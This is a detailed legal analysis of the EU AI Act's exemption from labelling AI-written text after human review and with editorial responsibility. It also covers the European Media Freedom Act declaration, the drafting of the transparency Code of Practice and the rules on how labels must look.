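The Guidelines set no minimum time per text and no maximum number of texts per editor, but they do not relax the standard for publishers with a large output. An editor who handles 240 texts in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. That may be enough to compare a 50-word summary with an article the editor has already read, but not to check a 700-word report on a bank's annual accounts. A publisher whose editors lack the time to review every text properly has to employ more reviewers, publish less, or label the texts they cannot review, since the Act does not prohibit unreviewed AI text.

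It is also unclear how thorough a fact-check must be. The Commission requires one that covers "the accuracy of the content", which could mean every claim or only the important ones. Many newspapers do not check every claim their human reporters make. A more workable reading is that the reviewer must check whatever would seriously mislead readers or harm someone if it were wrong, such as names, figures, quotations and accusations. A publisher that adopts this reading should list in advance what must be checked, so that busy editors do not leave things out.

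The European Commission defines editorial control by reference to a "responsible editorial entity" and gives an editor-in-chief as only one example. A news desk whose editors can approve, change or reject texts should therefore count too, so the editor-in-chief does not have to read everything. But somebody on that desk has to engage with the text, because authority that nobody uses is not control "exercised in practice".

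If editors read only a sample of the texts and release the rest unseen, the wording of the Act suggests that the texts in the sample are exempt and the others need a label, because the content itself must have undergone review or control. The European Commission also says that the duty to inform readers applies to each output of an AI system, so the exemption should apply output by output as well. A publisher could still argue that an editor who reads a sample, corrects the system's faults and can stop the service at any time controls the system's output in practice.

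A simple calculation supports the stricter reading. Suppose a system writes 1,000 local election reports and ten of them contain a serious error. An editor who picks 50 at random and catches every serious error in them still has about a 60% chance of finding none of the ten faulty reports. Even if the editor finds one, no human has checked the other 950. Sampling is a good way to judge how well the system works overall, but an editor learns very little from it about any particular report, which is all that report's reader sees.

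Whether approving a template is enough depends on when the AI writes the text. Suppose a language model drafts twenty sentences for reports on local air quality, an editor checks them all, and ordinary software then inserts each day's measurements according to fixed rules. The editor has reviewed all the AI-written text, so there is a good case for the exemption. The editor should also check the rules, because a sentence such as "Air quality remained good" becomes false if the software uses it on the wrong day.

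An editor who approves only a prompt or a model article has not reviewed the texts that the AI then writes for each town, because those texts did not yet exist. Approving the prompt resembles adopting an editorial policy, which is not enough on its own. A long record of accurate reports may justify trust in the system, but it does not mean that anyone has reviewed the next report. Each of these texts needs a label or an individual check.

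Translations raise the question of which knowledge is "relevant". The European Commission relates it to the subject under scrutiny, and its translation example does not mention languages. But the reviewer has to check whether the translation has the same meaning as the original, which requires understanding both. An editor who reads no Polish therefore cannot review the Polish version of a German article, however well they know the story.

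Translating the Polish text back into German by machine does not solve the problem, because the editor would then be examining another AI text. The second translation may also hide a mistake in the first, for instance by turning an ambiguous Polish phrase back into the German one the editor expects. Back-translation may help find obvious errors, but it comes close to automated review and is a poor basis for leaving off the label.

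A reviewer who reads only Polish is in a better position, because they can fact-check the Polish article by verifying names, figures and events independently, though a distorted quotation would be hard to spot without the original. The definition allows for "one or more" reviewers, so two people can also divide the work. A translator could compare the two versions while a reporter who knows the subject answers questions about the facts. For a short news item, one bilingual journalist will usually be enough.

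## Who holds editorial responsibility

Even a carefully reviewed text needs a label unless a natural or legal person also holds editorial responsibility for its publication. The AI Act does not define editorial responsibility, but in paragraph 138 of the Guidelines, the European Commission takes it to mean "ultimate legal responsibility" for publishing the text, including responsibility for the human review or editorial control. The holder can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company.

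One person can check a text while another holds editorial responsibility for it. If a newspaper pays an outside firm to check its AI-written election reports but is legally responsible for publishing them, it is also responsible for the quality of the checks. Software cannot hold editorial responsibility, because the Act requires a natural or legal person to hold it. An editorial board is a less obvious candidate than the Commission suggests, since many boards are groups of employees with no legal personality of their own. In such cases the company or individual members presumably hold the responsibility.

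### Organisations outside journalism

In the European Commission's newspaper example, the editor-in-chief controls the text and the publishing company holds editorial responsibility. Organisations outside the media can also hold it, such as a research centre for an academic blog that has passed internal peer review, or a civil protection agency for safety warnings that an official has approved. A listed company's reviewed sustainability report is also exempt from disclosure. The Commission does not say who is responsible for it, but presumably the company is.

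The Act's wording supports this broad reading, because it refers to any natural or legal person and does not mention the media. The condition therefore excludes very little, because most organisations that publish under their own name are legally responsible for what they publish. Whether they must label a text will usually depend on the review. A critic could object that a listed company has a financial interest in looking green and, unlike many newspapers, follows no journalistic code. The exemption addresses that difference only by requiring the company's reviewers to know the subject and check the facts.

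### Legal responsibility and effective control

EU media law has its own definition of editorial responsibility, in Article 2(8) of the *European Media Freedom Act* (EMFA, 2024). EMFA sets common rules for media services and protects their editorial independence. It defines editorial responsibility as effective control over both the selection and organisation of programmes or press publications, for the purpose of providing a media service. This applies "regardless of the existence of liability under national law".

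For an ordinary newspaper, both definitions identify the same company, which decides what to print and is liable for it. They give different answers when one party has control and another is liable. If a publisher registers a retired journalist as its legally responsible editor, but the journalist never sees a page before it goes to press, the journalist has legal responsibility without effective control. A student who chooses everything in a university newspaper has effective control but no legal responsibility if national law makes only the university liable.

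The EMFA definition is also narrower, because it applies only to media services. Recital 9 excludes corporate communication and the distribution of informational material for public or private bodies. The listed company and the civil protection agency would therefore not hold editorial responsibility for their texts under the EMFA, although they can under the AI Act. An online platform normally has no editorial responsibility for its users' posts, but under recital 11 it may be a media service provider for any section where it exercises editorial control, such as an edited news page.

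In paragraph 140, the European Commission tries to reconcile the definitions by saying that the AI Act's term should follow existing EU media law but remains a distinct concept that can apply in broader contexts and to other deployers. This works well for newspapers and explains why a public agency can qualify, but it does not settle what happens when one party has control and another is liable.

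A publisher would be unwise to rely on a figurehead like the retired journalist, because the responsible person must answer for both the review and the publication, and that responsibility means little without a say in either. The publishing company would usually still qualify, because it has control and can also be liable.

The student newspaper is a harder case because a student edits it while the university is liable for it. The drafters of the AI Act cut "is liable or" from the exemption, but the Commission's emphasis on legal responsibility reintroduces liability. The newspaper could therefore argue before the Court of Justice that the student's control is enough. If the same person had to have both control and liability, the newspaper would have no responsible party.

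### The declaration to very large platforms

Under Article 18 of the EMFA, media service providers can make a declaration to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A media service provider is a person or organisation that provides a media service professionally and holds editorial responsibility for its content. The declaration is voluntary, but it gives the provider some protection against the platform's content moderation. Before a platform suspends or hides the provider's content for breaking the platform's terms, it must give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. It must also prioritise the provider's complaints. Article 18 makes exceptions for illegal content and for certain duties under the Digital Services Act, including those on systemic risks and the protection of minors.

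The provider declares, among other things, that it is editorially independent of governments and political parties, and that it is subject to media regulation or follows a recognised self-regulation system. Under Article 18(1)(e), it also declares that it does not provide AI-generated content "without subjecting it to human review or editorial control".

The wording of the declaration does not require a provider to say whether or how it uses AI, although Taylor Wessing described it that way in 2025. An outlet that uses no AI can truthfully make the same declaration as one that does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality for media service providers* (2026) allow providers to add details about their AI use, such as which roles review AI content or take editorial responsibility for it. A platform should not reject a declaration because this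 information is missing.

The declaration and the review exemption share the phrase "human review or editorial control", but they differ in other ways.

| Point | EMFA declaration | AI Act text duty and exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | AI-generated content of any kind | Text on matters of public interest |
| Human text that AI has altered | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Unreviewed AI text with a label | Contradicts the declaration | Complies with the text duty |
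| Editorial responsibility | Part of the definition of a media service provider | A separate condition of the exemption |
| What the outlet must get right | Its practice as a whole | Each text |

A newspaper that automatically publishes AI-written storm warnings with a clear label complies with the text duty. But it cannot truthfully make the declaration, because Article 18 does not accept a label as a substitute for review. To get the platform safeguards, it would have to review the warnings or stop publishing them. The clause does not limit the declaration to what the newspaper posts on the platform, though the newspaper might argue for that limit because Article 18 is about such posts.

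A media company can make the declaration without claiming the review exemption, because it may review all its AI text and still choose to label it. The European Commission also says that its guidance on the declaration does not affect Article 50. Taylor Wessing overstates the connection when it says that a company making the declaration is in effect claiming the exemption as well. Still, the two are hard to separate in practice because platforms must publish the declarations. An outlet that makes one and leaves its AI text unlabelled has therefore publicly asserted the main fact on which its exemption depends.

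If such an outlet sends out an unlabelled AI-written news alert that nobody has reviewed, it breaches the text duty and its declaration is also untrue. The market surveillance authority deals with the missing label. Fact-checkers and other civil society organisations can alert the platform to the untrue declaration, and the platform should then seek confirmation from the media regulator or the self-regulatory body.

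The European Commission says that a platform may invalidate an accepted declaration only if the provider no longer fulfils one of the declaration's elements. One missed check in a newsroom that reviews everything else probably should not be enough to invalidate the declaration, although its wording allows no exceptions. A provider whose declaration is invalidated loses the 24-hour notice and the other safeguards, but can challenge the platform's decision through mediation or out-of-court dispute settlement.

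A platform's acceptance of the declaration does not prove that the review exemption applies to any particular text. The platform can also still add its own AI label to a newspaper's post despite the declaration. Under recital 51, labelling in line with the platform's terms and EU law does not count as restricting visibility. The newspaper therefore has no right to advance notice of the label, even if the review exemption meant it did not have to label the text.

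### Whether readers must be able to find out who is responsible

The European Commission says the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be public and easy to find. The details can be those of a person, an organisation or a post such as editor-in-chief. A website can put them in its terms and conditions or other legal information, and a printed publication can put them in its colophon, the notice that identifies the publisher. The standard for labels is stricter, because the Commission considers a disclosure only in the terms of use too easy to miss.

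In *Who has to say it was AI?* (2026), which introduces a study of how newsrooms apply the rule, the Media and Journalism Research Center reads the law as probably not requiring outlets to publicly name the responsible editor. The Center does not count a failure to do so as a violation.

Both positions can be correct. The exemption applies where someone "holds editorial responsibility", as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Act, and a person can hold responsibility without announcing it. The Commission bases its recommendation on public accountability, trust and existing media standards, and the Guidelines are not binding. An outlet therefore does not lose the exemption merely by naming nobody. But it departs from the interpretation that national authorities are likely to follow, and it may find it harder to convince them that anyone was responsible.

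The disagreement is also smaller than it seems, because the Media and Journalism Research Center means the responsible editor, whereas the Commission would accept the publishing company's name. A newspaper that gives its company name and an email address in its legal notice has done what the Commission recommends, even if readers can't tell which editor approved an article. Taylor Wessing had asked in 2025 whether the exemption might require public attribution or authorship, and the Commission's answer does not include a byline.

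Article 6(1) of the EMFA requires media service providers to make their legal name and contact details easily and directly accessible. Because a media service provider holds editorial responsibility by definition, its legal name will normally identify the responsible party. The EMFA does not impose this duty on the listed company or the civil protection agency for the texts in the Commission's examples. The recommendation in the Guidelines therefore matters more for them, although other laws may require them to identify themselves.

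### Agency copy and syndicated text

When a newspaper prints an agency's AI-written report, the disclosure duty and editorial responsibility can fall on different organisations. The agency is the deployer because it decided to use the AI. The newspaper has no authority over the AI, but it decides to publish the report and is normally legally responsible for doing so.

A news agency cannot avoid the duty by arguing that only its clients can read its wire service. Article 50(4) covers published AI-generated text and does not require the deployer, in this case the agency, to be the publisher.

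The exemption requires a review and a responsible person, but the Act does not require them to come from the same organisation, so an agency's review should still count when a newspaper runs the text unchanged. But under the European Commission's reading, whoever is responsible for the publication also answers for the review. The newspaper would therefore be wise to get a contractual assurance that the agency's editors have properly reviewed any AI text.

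The Commission gives no example involving news agencies, so the outcomes below are inferences from its general rules. They assume that the text is on a matter of public interest and that someone holds editorial responsibility.

| What happens to the text | Label needed? | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| The agency reviews its AI text and the newspaper runs it unchanged | Probably not | The agency should confirm its review to clients |
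| The agency sends unreviewed AI text and the newspaper runs it unchanged | Yes | The agency should supply a label and require clients to keep it |
| The agency sends unreviewed AI text and a newspaper editor reviews it | Probably not in that newspaper | The newspaper should make sure its own review is adequate |
| The newspaper uses AI to rewrite the agency's text | Yes, unless someone reviews the new version | The newspaper, as deployer of its own AI system |

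The rules leave a gap if the agency labels an unreviewed text and the newspaper deletes the label. The newspaper is responsible for what it prints, but the disclosure duty for text applies to deployers, and the newspaper is not one. The European Commission strongly encourages distributors to preserve labels, and says that other laws or professional rules may require them to label content. As far as the AI Act is concerned, the agency's main protection is its contract with the newspaper.

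A newspaper cannot create this gap by outsourcing its use of AI to an agency. If it orders AI-written reports on every local council and decides how the agency uses the system, it has the kind of authority that makes it a deployer.

Syndicated text, which one supplier sells to several publishers, can need a label in one publication but not in another. Suppose an American syndicate sells an unreviewed AI-written health column to an Irish and a Maltese newspaper. The text duty applies to the syndicate because it authorises distribution in the Union. The Irish newspaper has a health editor check the column before publication, while the Maltese newspaper's website imports it automatically. The column then needs a label in the Maltese newspaper but probably not in the Irish one. The syndicate should send the column with a label and let clients remove it only after a proper review.

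### Bloggers and anonymous sites

One person can meet both conditions of the exemption. For example, a freelance journalist who earns a living from a newsletter can review an AI-drafted article and also hold editorial responsibility for it. The EMFA covers freelancers, but only if their publishing is an economic activity. Ó Fathaigh, Seipp and van Drunen (2023) criticised this approach when the EMFA was still a proposal, arguing that defining the media as a service appears to conflict with human rights law, which defines them by their function.

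The review exemption is available whether or not the publisher runs a media service. A volunteer who publishes AI-assisted articles for a campaign group can use it if the volunteer or the group holds editorial responsibility. Someone who blogs purely as a private hobby may not need the exemption, because the text duty may not apply to them.

The Commission's recommendation on naming is harder on individuals than on companies. A company can give a job title and a shared email address, but a sole blogger has only their own name to give. A blogger who writes about organised crime under a pseudonym may have good reason to keep their real name private, but the Commission makes no exception for such cases. Since the Act does not require public naming, the blogger could still hold editorial responsibility and disclose their identity only to the authority.

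An anonymous website that publishes AI-written articles on EU policy could make the same argument. Someone may well be legally responsible for the site, even if readers cannot find out who. But if the operator also refuses to identify a responsible person to the authority, the authority has little reason to accept the exemption. And if the site is a professional media service, hiding its legal name from readers breaches Article 6(1) of the EMFA, whether or not its articles need a label.

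## How a publisher shows that the exemption applies

If an authority asks why an AI-written article has no label, the publisher has to show that someone reviewed it and that someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A company can usually show responsibility easily by pointing to its legal notice. Review is harder to show because it happens inside the newsroom before publication, and the article looks the same with or without it. Article 50(4) does not specify what counts as proof of review.

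The main dispute about proof, which arose while experts were drafting the Code of Practice, was over how much paperwork a publisher should have to keep and whether the press should have to keep any.

### Measure 5.3 of the first draft

Work on the Code began in September 2025, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office led the drafting. Three of them, Anja Bechmann, Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan, handled the rules for deployers. They drew on 187 written submissions to a public consultation and on workshops with companies, academics, civil society groups and member states.

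The experts left the definition of the Act's terms to the Guidelines, whose first draft did not appear until May 2026. The experts therefore had to propose how to prove human review before the Commission had defined that term.

Their proposal was Measure 5.3. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025), in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, asked anyone relying on the review exemption to set up internal procedures and keep "minimal documentation" of the review. The documentation had to include at least:

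- the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility
- an overview of the organisational and technical measures, and the staff, that ensured adequate review before publication
- the date of the review and approval
- a reference to the final approved version, such as a file name or web address

A publisher could write the first two items once and update them occasionally. The date and the reference concern a single text, so each AI-assisted article would have needed its own entry. A newspaper that used AI on 60 articles a day would have made about 22,000 entries a year. The draft allowed documentation in proportion to the publisher's size and left details such as the nature of the review optional.

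### The journalists' unions object

In a joint letter, *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists called the measure an "unacceptable formalisation and documentation obligation" and said they expected it to be difficult to implement.

The unions' main concern was that if an outlet can use the exemption only by keeping certain records, this "opens the door to indirect governmental oversight of editorial decisions". They did not describe the mechanism in the letter, but an authority that wants to verify the exemption will ask for the records and will then be examining how an editor came to approve a story. The unions considered this hard to reconcile with the constitutional protection of the press in Sweden and Norway. They also argued, without explaining how, that the measure would undermine the exemptions for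 journalism in data protection law.

The unions thought the records were unnecessary as well as intrusive. They argued that law and press ethics already govern editorial control, whatever tools a newsroom uses, so the risk of harm is lower than with other publishers. They proposed instead that authorities should presume that certain media outlets exercise editorial control if they are legally responsible for what they publish. They cited Article 18 of the EMFA, which covers media companies' declarations to very large platforms, as a precedent for singling out such outlets.

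That precedent is weaker than it looks, because Article 18 requires an outlet to declare specifically that it reviews AI content. The outlet's legal responsibility is not enough to establish that review.

A strict Measure 5.3 would have put some pressure even on newspapers that chose not to sign the Code. The Code is voluntary, so the measure would have bound only signatories, but the Commission now expects other publishers to compare their own practices with the Code.

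### The case for keeping records

Without records, an authority has no good way to tell whether a publisher reviewed its AI-written articles. Suppose two websites that keep no records each publish 300 unlabelled AI-written articles on municipal budgets in a month. Both say that an editor checked every article, but only the first is telling the truth. Looking for mistakes wouldn't show the authority which one it is, because an editor can miss errors and an unreviewed article can be accurate.

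Now suppose both sites logged their approvals. According to the second site's log, one editor approved all 300 articles in 50 minutes, or ten seconds each. That is strong evidence of the cursory approval that the Guidelines rule out. The first site can use its log to support its account.

The reference to the final version would also have let an authority compare the approved version with the published one and see whether AI had changed the text after sign-off. A substantive change of that kind ends the exemption.

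Even so, the date and file name recorded under Measure 5.3 would have shown only that somebody approved a text, not that they checked any facts in it. An editor who approves a text without reading it creates the same entry as one who spends an hour checking it by telephone. To prove the fact-check, a publisher would have to record which claims the editor verified and how, and such a record could expose unpublished material or a confidential source. The unions' objection therefore applies most strongly to the records that would be most useful to an authority.

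Most publishers are legally responsible for what they publish, so the unions' proposed presumption, if it were based on that alone, would protect both a serious newspaper and a site full of AI articles that nobody had read before publication. The unions wanted it only for "certain" outlets, so someone would have had to decide which ones.

### From the second draft to Commitment 4

The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), from March 2026, dropped the approval date and the reference to the final version. It also let media service providers that are subject to professional standards rely on their existing processes, and added that the documentation should not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources.

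These changes closely match the unions' complaints. In their introduction, the experts say only that they turned elements going beyond the Act into voluntary measures. They do not mention these changes, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

The second draft still required "minimal documentation" demonstrating that the texts had undergone review, which seemed hard for a publisher to provide without keeping a record for each text. The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 10 June 2026) replaced the documentation with internal policies and stated that signatories need not document individual reviews.

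| Point | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds editorial responsibility | Record name, role and contact details | Same | Same, but only for ordinary signatories |
| Overview of review measures and staff | Required | Required | Required, but only for ordinary signatories |
| Date of approval | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Reference to the final version | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
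| Proof of individual reviews | "Minimal documentation" | "Minimal documentation" | Not required |
| Public contact details | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
| Media service providers | No special rule | May rely on existing processes | May rely on existing procedures and standards |

The final rule is Commitment 4, which treats two groups differently.

**Ordinary signatories** must have a policy that requires human review or editorial control before publication and identifies the person or organisation with editorial responsibility. The policy must also outline the measures and staff devoted to the review. It can build on existing processes and should be proportionate to the signatory's size and resources. The signatory must publish the contact details if they are not already public. It may also record more about the review or the use of AI.

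A two-page document might be enough for a small research institute. It could name the director as the responsible person, list the researchers who check AI-drafted briefings in each field, and require one of them to approve each briefing before it goes online. The institute would not have to log each approval.

Media service providers can use the exemption by applying the review procedures and professional standards they already have. To qualify, a signatory must meet the EMFA's definition and already be subject to editorial standards and to a regulatory, co-regulatory or self-regulatory framework. A newspaper that answers to a press council should meet both requirements. A commercial news site outside any such framework may meet the EMFA's definition and still have to write the policy. The Code commits "all other Signatories", meaning those outside the media group, to adopt policies, although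 Munch summarises it as committing all signatories.

An error in the Code could mislead publishers on this point. The introduction to the deployer section says it covers text without review or control "and where no natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility". Read literally, this leaves out an unreviewed AI article for which a newspaper takes responsibility. Article 50(4) still requires a label in that case, and the Code cannot change the Act.

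### Whether the press got its presumption

Under the presumption the unions wanted, a newspaper would prove that it is legally responsible for what it publishes. The authority would then have to accept that an editor had controlled the text until it found evidence to the contrary.

Under Commitment 4, a media company can rely on the exemption "by applying" its procedures, which means that its staff must have followed them. In the Guidelines, the European Commission (2026) likewise lets media service providers rely on their existing processes, but says that the mere existence of an editorial policy does not satisfy the review condition. A newspaper's status affects which procedures it can use, but does not establish that anyone used them on a given day.

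Suppose a regional newspaper requires a desk editor to read every AI-written text, but a software fault sends out an AI-written alert about a hospital closure before anyone has seen it. Under Commitment 4, the alert needs a label because the newspaper did not apply its own procedure. It would not need one if the law treated legal responsibility as conclusive proof of control.

A conclusive presumption would also have been hard to reconcile with the Act, which makes review and responsibility separate conditions. If responsibility proved review, the review condition would have no effect on the press. A rebuttable presumption would have been easier to defend, but a voluntary code could not have required national authorities or courts to apply it.

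In practice, the result may still come close to a rebuttable presumption of control. The newspaper doesn't have to keep a record of each review, so when an authority asks about an article, the main evidence may be the newspaper's own description of its routine. An authority that accepts this description unless something contradicts it is in effect presuming control, but an authority could instead ask for evidence about the particular article. Article 50(4) does not assign the burden of proof, and the Commission's statement that media companies may rely on their existing processes could support either approach.

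The unions therefore won most of the argument about paperwork but did not get the rule they proposed. Their worry about state oversight partly remains, because an authority checking Commitment 4 would have to look at a newspaper's editorial procedures. Under the Code, the commitment "shall in no way affect" editorial independence or source protection, which gives an editor a reason to refuse a request for notes or unpublished drafts.

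Ordinary signatories can also have a review policy but fail to carry out the review. The research institute could have the document that Commitment 4 requires and still post a briefing that nobody had read before publication. If that briefing had no label, the institute would breach the Act. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

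To be able to defend a particular article, a publisher should therefore keep more records than the Code requires. Many publishing systems already store each version of a text, along with who saved it and when. That history can show what a human changed, how long the text was open and whether AI altered it after approval. A one-line note from the reviewer, such as "figures checked against the council minutes", adds some evidence of the fact-check. The publisher should store notes about confidential sources separately, so that it can show an authority the history without exposing anyone.

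### What signing changes

The Code became official in July 2026. According to the law firm MLGTS, the Commission gave its favourable opinion on 8 July and the AI Board gave its assessment on 9 July. If they had found the Code inadequate, the Commission could have adopted common rules binding on every provider and deployer covered by Article 50(2) or 50(4).

The main benefit of signing the Code concerns supervision. The European Commission says that it and the national authorities will focus on whether signatories have carried out the Code's measures. A publisher active in several countries can refer to the same document in each of them, and an authority may count adherence in its favour when setting a fine. However, the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Omnibus rules out a presumption that signatories comply. The Commission therefore overstates the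 effect of signing when it calls it a "legally certain" way to demonstrate compliance.

A publisher cannot sign Commitment 4 alone, because an organisation must sign the whole provider section, the whole deployer section or both, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). A newspaper that signs the deployer section also agrees to follow the rules on labels, keep internal processes for applying them, and make its staff aware of the duty. It must look into substantiated reports of missing or incorrect labels and correct any breach without undue delay. A senior executive has to sign and can later withdraw by letter, but the newspaper then loses the benefits of signing.

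A publisher can decline to sign the Code without breaching the Act. It must then show by "other adequate means" that it complies, and each national authority assesses those means for itself, according to the European Commission's main page about the Code. The publisher should be able to explain and document why its measures are sufficient. The Guidelines recommend a gap analysis, which compares the publisher's own measures with those in the Code.

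The European Commission also warns that non-signatories "may be subject to a larger number of requests for information or access" because authorities know less about how they comply. For deployers, these requests would concern labelling practices, presumably including the reasons for leaving a label off.

This makes sense for a company that would otherwise have to write a policy under Commitment 4, because the policy gives the authority something to examine. It is less convincing for newspapers. A newspaper that signs tells the authority only that it applies its existing editorial procedures, so the authority knows no more about them than about those of a rival that did not sign. If authorities still sent the rival more requests, they would be pressuring newspapers to join a voluntary scheme, and the unions' fear of indirect oversight would seem better founded. The Commission says only that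 authorities may send more requests to publishers that do not sign.

A newspaper gains little from signing the Code if it only wants to rely on the exemption. The Guidelines let media service providers use their existing processes whether or not they have signed, and describe the Code as especially useful for deployers that are not media service providers. A newspaper's gap analysis for the exemption could be very short, since it should already be doing what the Code calls for. Signing is more useful to a newspaper that regularly publishes labelled AI text and wants assurance that its labels are acceptable.

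### Who has signed

The European Commission (2026) lists 266 organisations as signatories as of 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 219 signed the deployer section and 103 the provider section, so 56 signed both.

Advertising agencies, consultancies and small technology firms make up much of the deployer list. The advertising network McCann appears seven times, through offices in south-eastern Europe. The larger companies include Lufthansa, Iberdrola, Lenovo and Bulgari. Several public bodies have also signed, including the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and Barcelona's provincial council. The policy requirement in Commitment 4 is relevant to these public bodies because they publish text on matters of public interest, even though they are not newspapers.

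At least ten news organisations have signed the deployer section, or about one signatory in twenty. Four are Lithuanian: Delfi, 15min, Lrytas and Bernardinai.lt. The Greek signatories include the news sites Dimokratia.gr, Estianews.gr, Eleftheria.gr, Antinews.gr and Dealnews.gr, and Alter Ego Media, which owns the newspapers *Ta Nea* and *To Vima*. The list contains no national public broadcaster and none of the large news agencies, such as Agence France-Presse, Reuters or Germany's dpa.

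The concentration in two countries suggests that publishers there coordinated or followed one another, but the list does not include their reasons. A missing signature does not show that a newspaper rejects the duty or lacks proper review. Most publishers may have concluded that they could rely on their existing procedures. Press associations could still make the Code more useful to publishers, because it allows signatories and their associations to agree on good practices for a whole sector if they publish them online. In such a document, journalists rather than an authority could set out what evidence of review a newsroom should keep.

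## What the disclosure must look like

Where the text duty applies, Article 50(5) requires a label that is clear and distinguishable, appears by the time readers first encounter the text, and meets any accessibility rules that apply to the publisher.

### Clear, distinguishable and on time

The European Commission considers a label clear if readers notice it, understand it easily and can access it, and distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from other information and its surroundings. The words "AI-generated" in pale grey type between a byline and an advertisement would be easy to understand, but many readers would miss them.

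The Commission rejects notices placed in terms of use or hidden under layers of menus. An information button that shows "written by AI" only after a tap would also fail, because readers must be able to see the label without a tool or any special action.

A machine-readable mark fails for the same reason, and many readers could not check one. The Code of Practice (Bontcheva et al.) does not require providers to watermark texts shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). For longer plain text, it lets providers restrict the detection tool to verified experts because the results are less reliable.

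A site-wide notice such as "We sometimes use AI" is not enough either, because the duty applies to each AI output and the notice does not tell readers which articles it concerns. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* quotes a guide by the product manager Gianna Brachetti-Truskawa, who considers a footer notice too late. The Guidelines do not mention footers, but they support her view, because the Commission gives the start of a text as its example of first exposure.

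Readers have their first exposure to an article at different times, so the label has to stay on an unreviewed article for as long as people can read it. Where readers are likely to miss the beginning, the Commission expects further disclosure later on, if possible. On a newspaper's live blog, for example, many people see only the latest entries, so each AI-written entry should have its own label.

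Article 50 adds no accessibility rules to those in existing law, such as the Web Accessibility Directive for public bodies. A publisher not covered by those laws still has to consider disabled readers, because the Commission defines "clear" to include access for them. For example, a blind person using a screen reader would miss the disclosure if it were an icon without a text description.

### What the Code requires of a label

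In the Code, "will" introduces a mandatory measure, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce voluntary ones. The table applies the deployer section to text.

| Point | Mandatory for signatories | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Main element | The capital letters "AI", equal in height | Using the EU icon rather than an equivalent label |
| Further wording | None | Adding "generated" or "modified", and saying what AI changed |
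| Appearance | Readable and recognisable against any background | Choice of size, colour and typeface |
| Position | Clear and consistent, for example above the text or near the headline | Labelling only the AI-written part, where appropriate |
| Single words and brief phrases | Some form of disclosure | A notice beside the text or at the start of a session, if a label would make the text hard to read |
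| Onward distribution | Best efforts to take it into account | Working with distributors to preserve the label |

The Act does not prescribe the letters "AI", so a label reading "A computer program wrote this article" could satisfy Article 50(5) even though it would break the Code's design rule. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the mandatory measures as necessary for compliance with the Act.

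In *A set of icons in the Slovenian language for labelling content*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, allows labels other than the EU icon but expects them to follow the Code's design and placement rules, and it does not limit this expectation to signatories. A Slovenian publisher that designs its own label would be wise to follow those rules even if it has not signed the Code.

The English abbreviation can also make the label less clear. German readers know artificial intelligence as "KI", but a German signatory cannot use "KI-generiert" alone unless national language law rules out English. It could print "AI" followed by a German explanation. AKOS offers Slovenian versions of the icons, but it cites public need rather than a language law, so a signatory should check that they fit the Code before using them.

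### The EU icon

The EU icon is free to use and comes in three variants. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* gives their meanings:

- "AI" alone means that AI was involved in creating the text. Publishers can also combine it with their own wording.
- "AI GENERATED" means that AI produced the whole text, with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting. AI news summaries are one of the examples.
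- "AI MODIFIED" means that AI changed part of a text that a person had already written.

A publisher that uses the official icon is still responsible for making the disclosure adequate. A tiny icon at the bottom of a long article would not be adequate.

The basic icon is also ambiguous in a newspaper, because the letters "AI" above an article about AI regulation could look like the name of the section. Versions with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity in the Commission's user tests, but the word remained voluntary. According to PPC Land, the law firm Bird & Bird sees copyright as one possible reason, because "generated" may imply that the text has no human author and therefore no copyright protection.

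The concern seems limited, because the Commission says that a label on a deep fake does not in itself affect copyright, and the same should hold for text. An "AI GENERATED" label might still complicate a publisher's lawsuit against someone who copied its article.

Other symbols are easier to misread. Friedman (2026), in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, warns that the sparkle symbol used in many apps often means "AI-powered feature" rather than "AI made this content". He recommends adding plain words to any icon.

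### "Generated" and "manipulated" in a notice

Article 50(4) does not require the notice to specify whether AI generated or manipulated the text. A publisher that wants to be specific can write "generated" for new text and "modified" for existing text that AI altered. "Modified" is better in a notice than the legal term "manipulated", which can suggest intent to deceive.

The wordings below are illustrations for texts that nobody has properly reviewed.

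| What the AI did | Possible notice |
|---|---|
| Wrote a report from a prompt | "AI-generated article" |
| Summarised a reporter's article | "AI-generated summary" |
| Rewrote a reporter's article for children | "Article modified by AI" |
| Translated a reporter's article | "Translated by AI" |
| Added one paragraph | "AI-generated paragraph", next to that paragraph |
| Drafted an article to which a reporter added interviews | "Written partly by AI" |

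The last text fits neither of the two longer icons, because AI did not generate all of it and it did not begin as a human text. The basic icon with the publisher's own wording is the best choice.

The label "AI-assisted" is riskier because it could mean that a reporter used AI only to transcribe an interview, which would understate AI's role if a model wrote the whole article. None of the official documents approves or prohibits the phrase, but a reader who misunderstands it has not received clear information.

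The law does not require the notice to name the tool, identify the passages it wrote, describe what a human did or warn of errors. Bontcheva and colleagues explain that labels indicate a text's origin, not its trustworthiness. They encourage signatories to provide more detail in a second layer, such as one that opens with a click, but the basic disclosure must already be visible.

Under the Code, labelling also does not release a signatory from its other legal obligations, so a newspaper could still be liable for a defamatory article that it labelled correctly. The guide that PPC Land quotes suggests that labelling keeps liability "attached to the AI system itself", but an AI system cannot be sued or fined.

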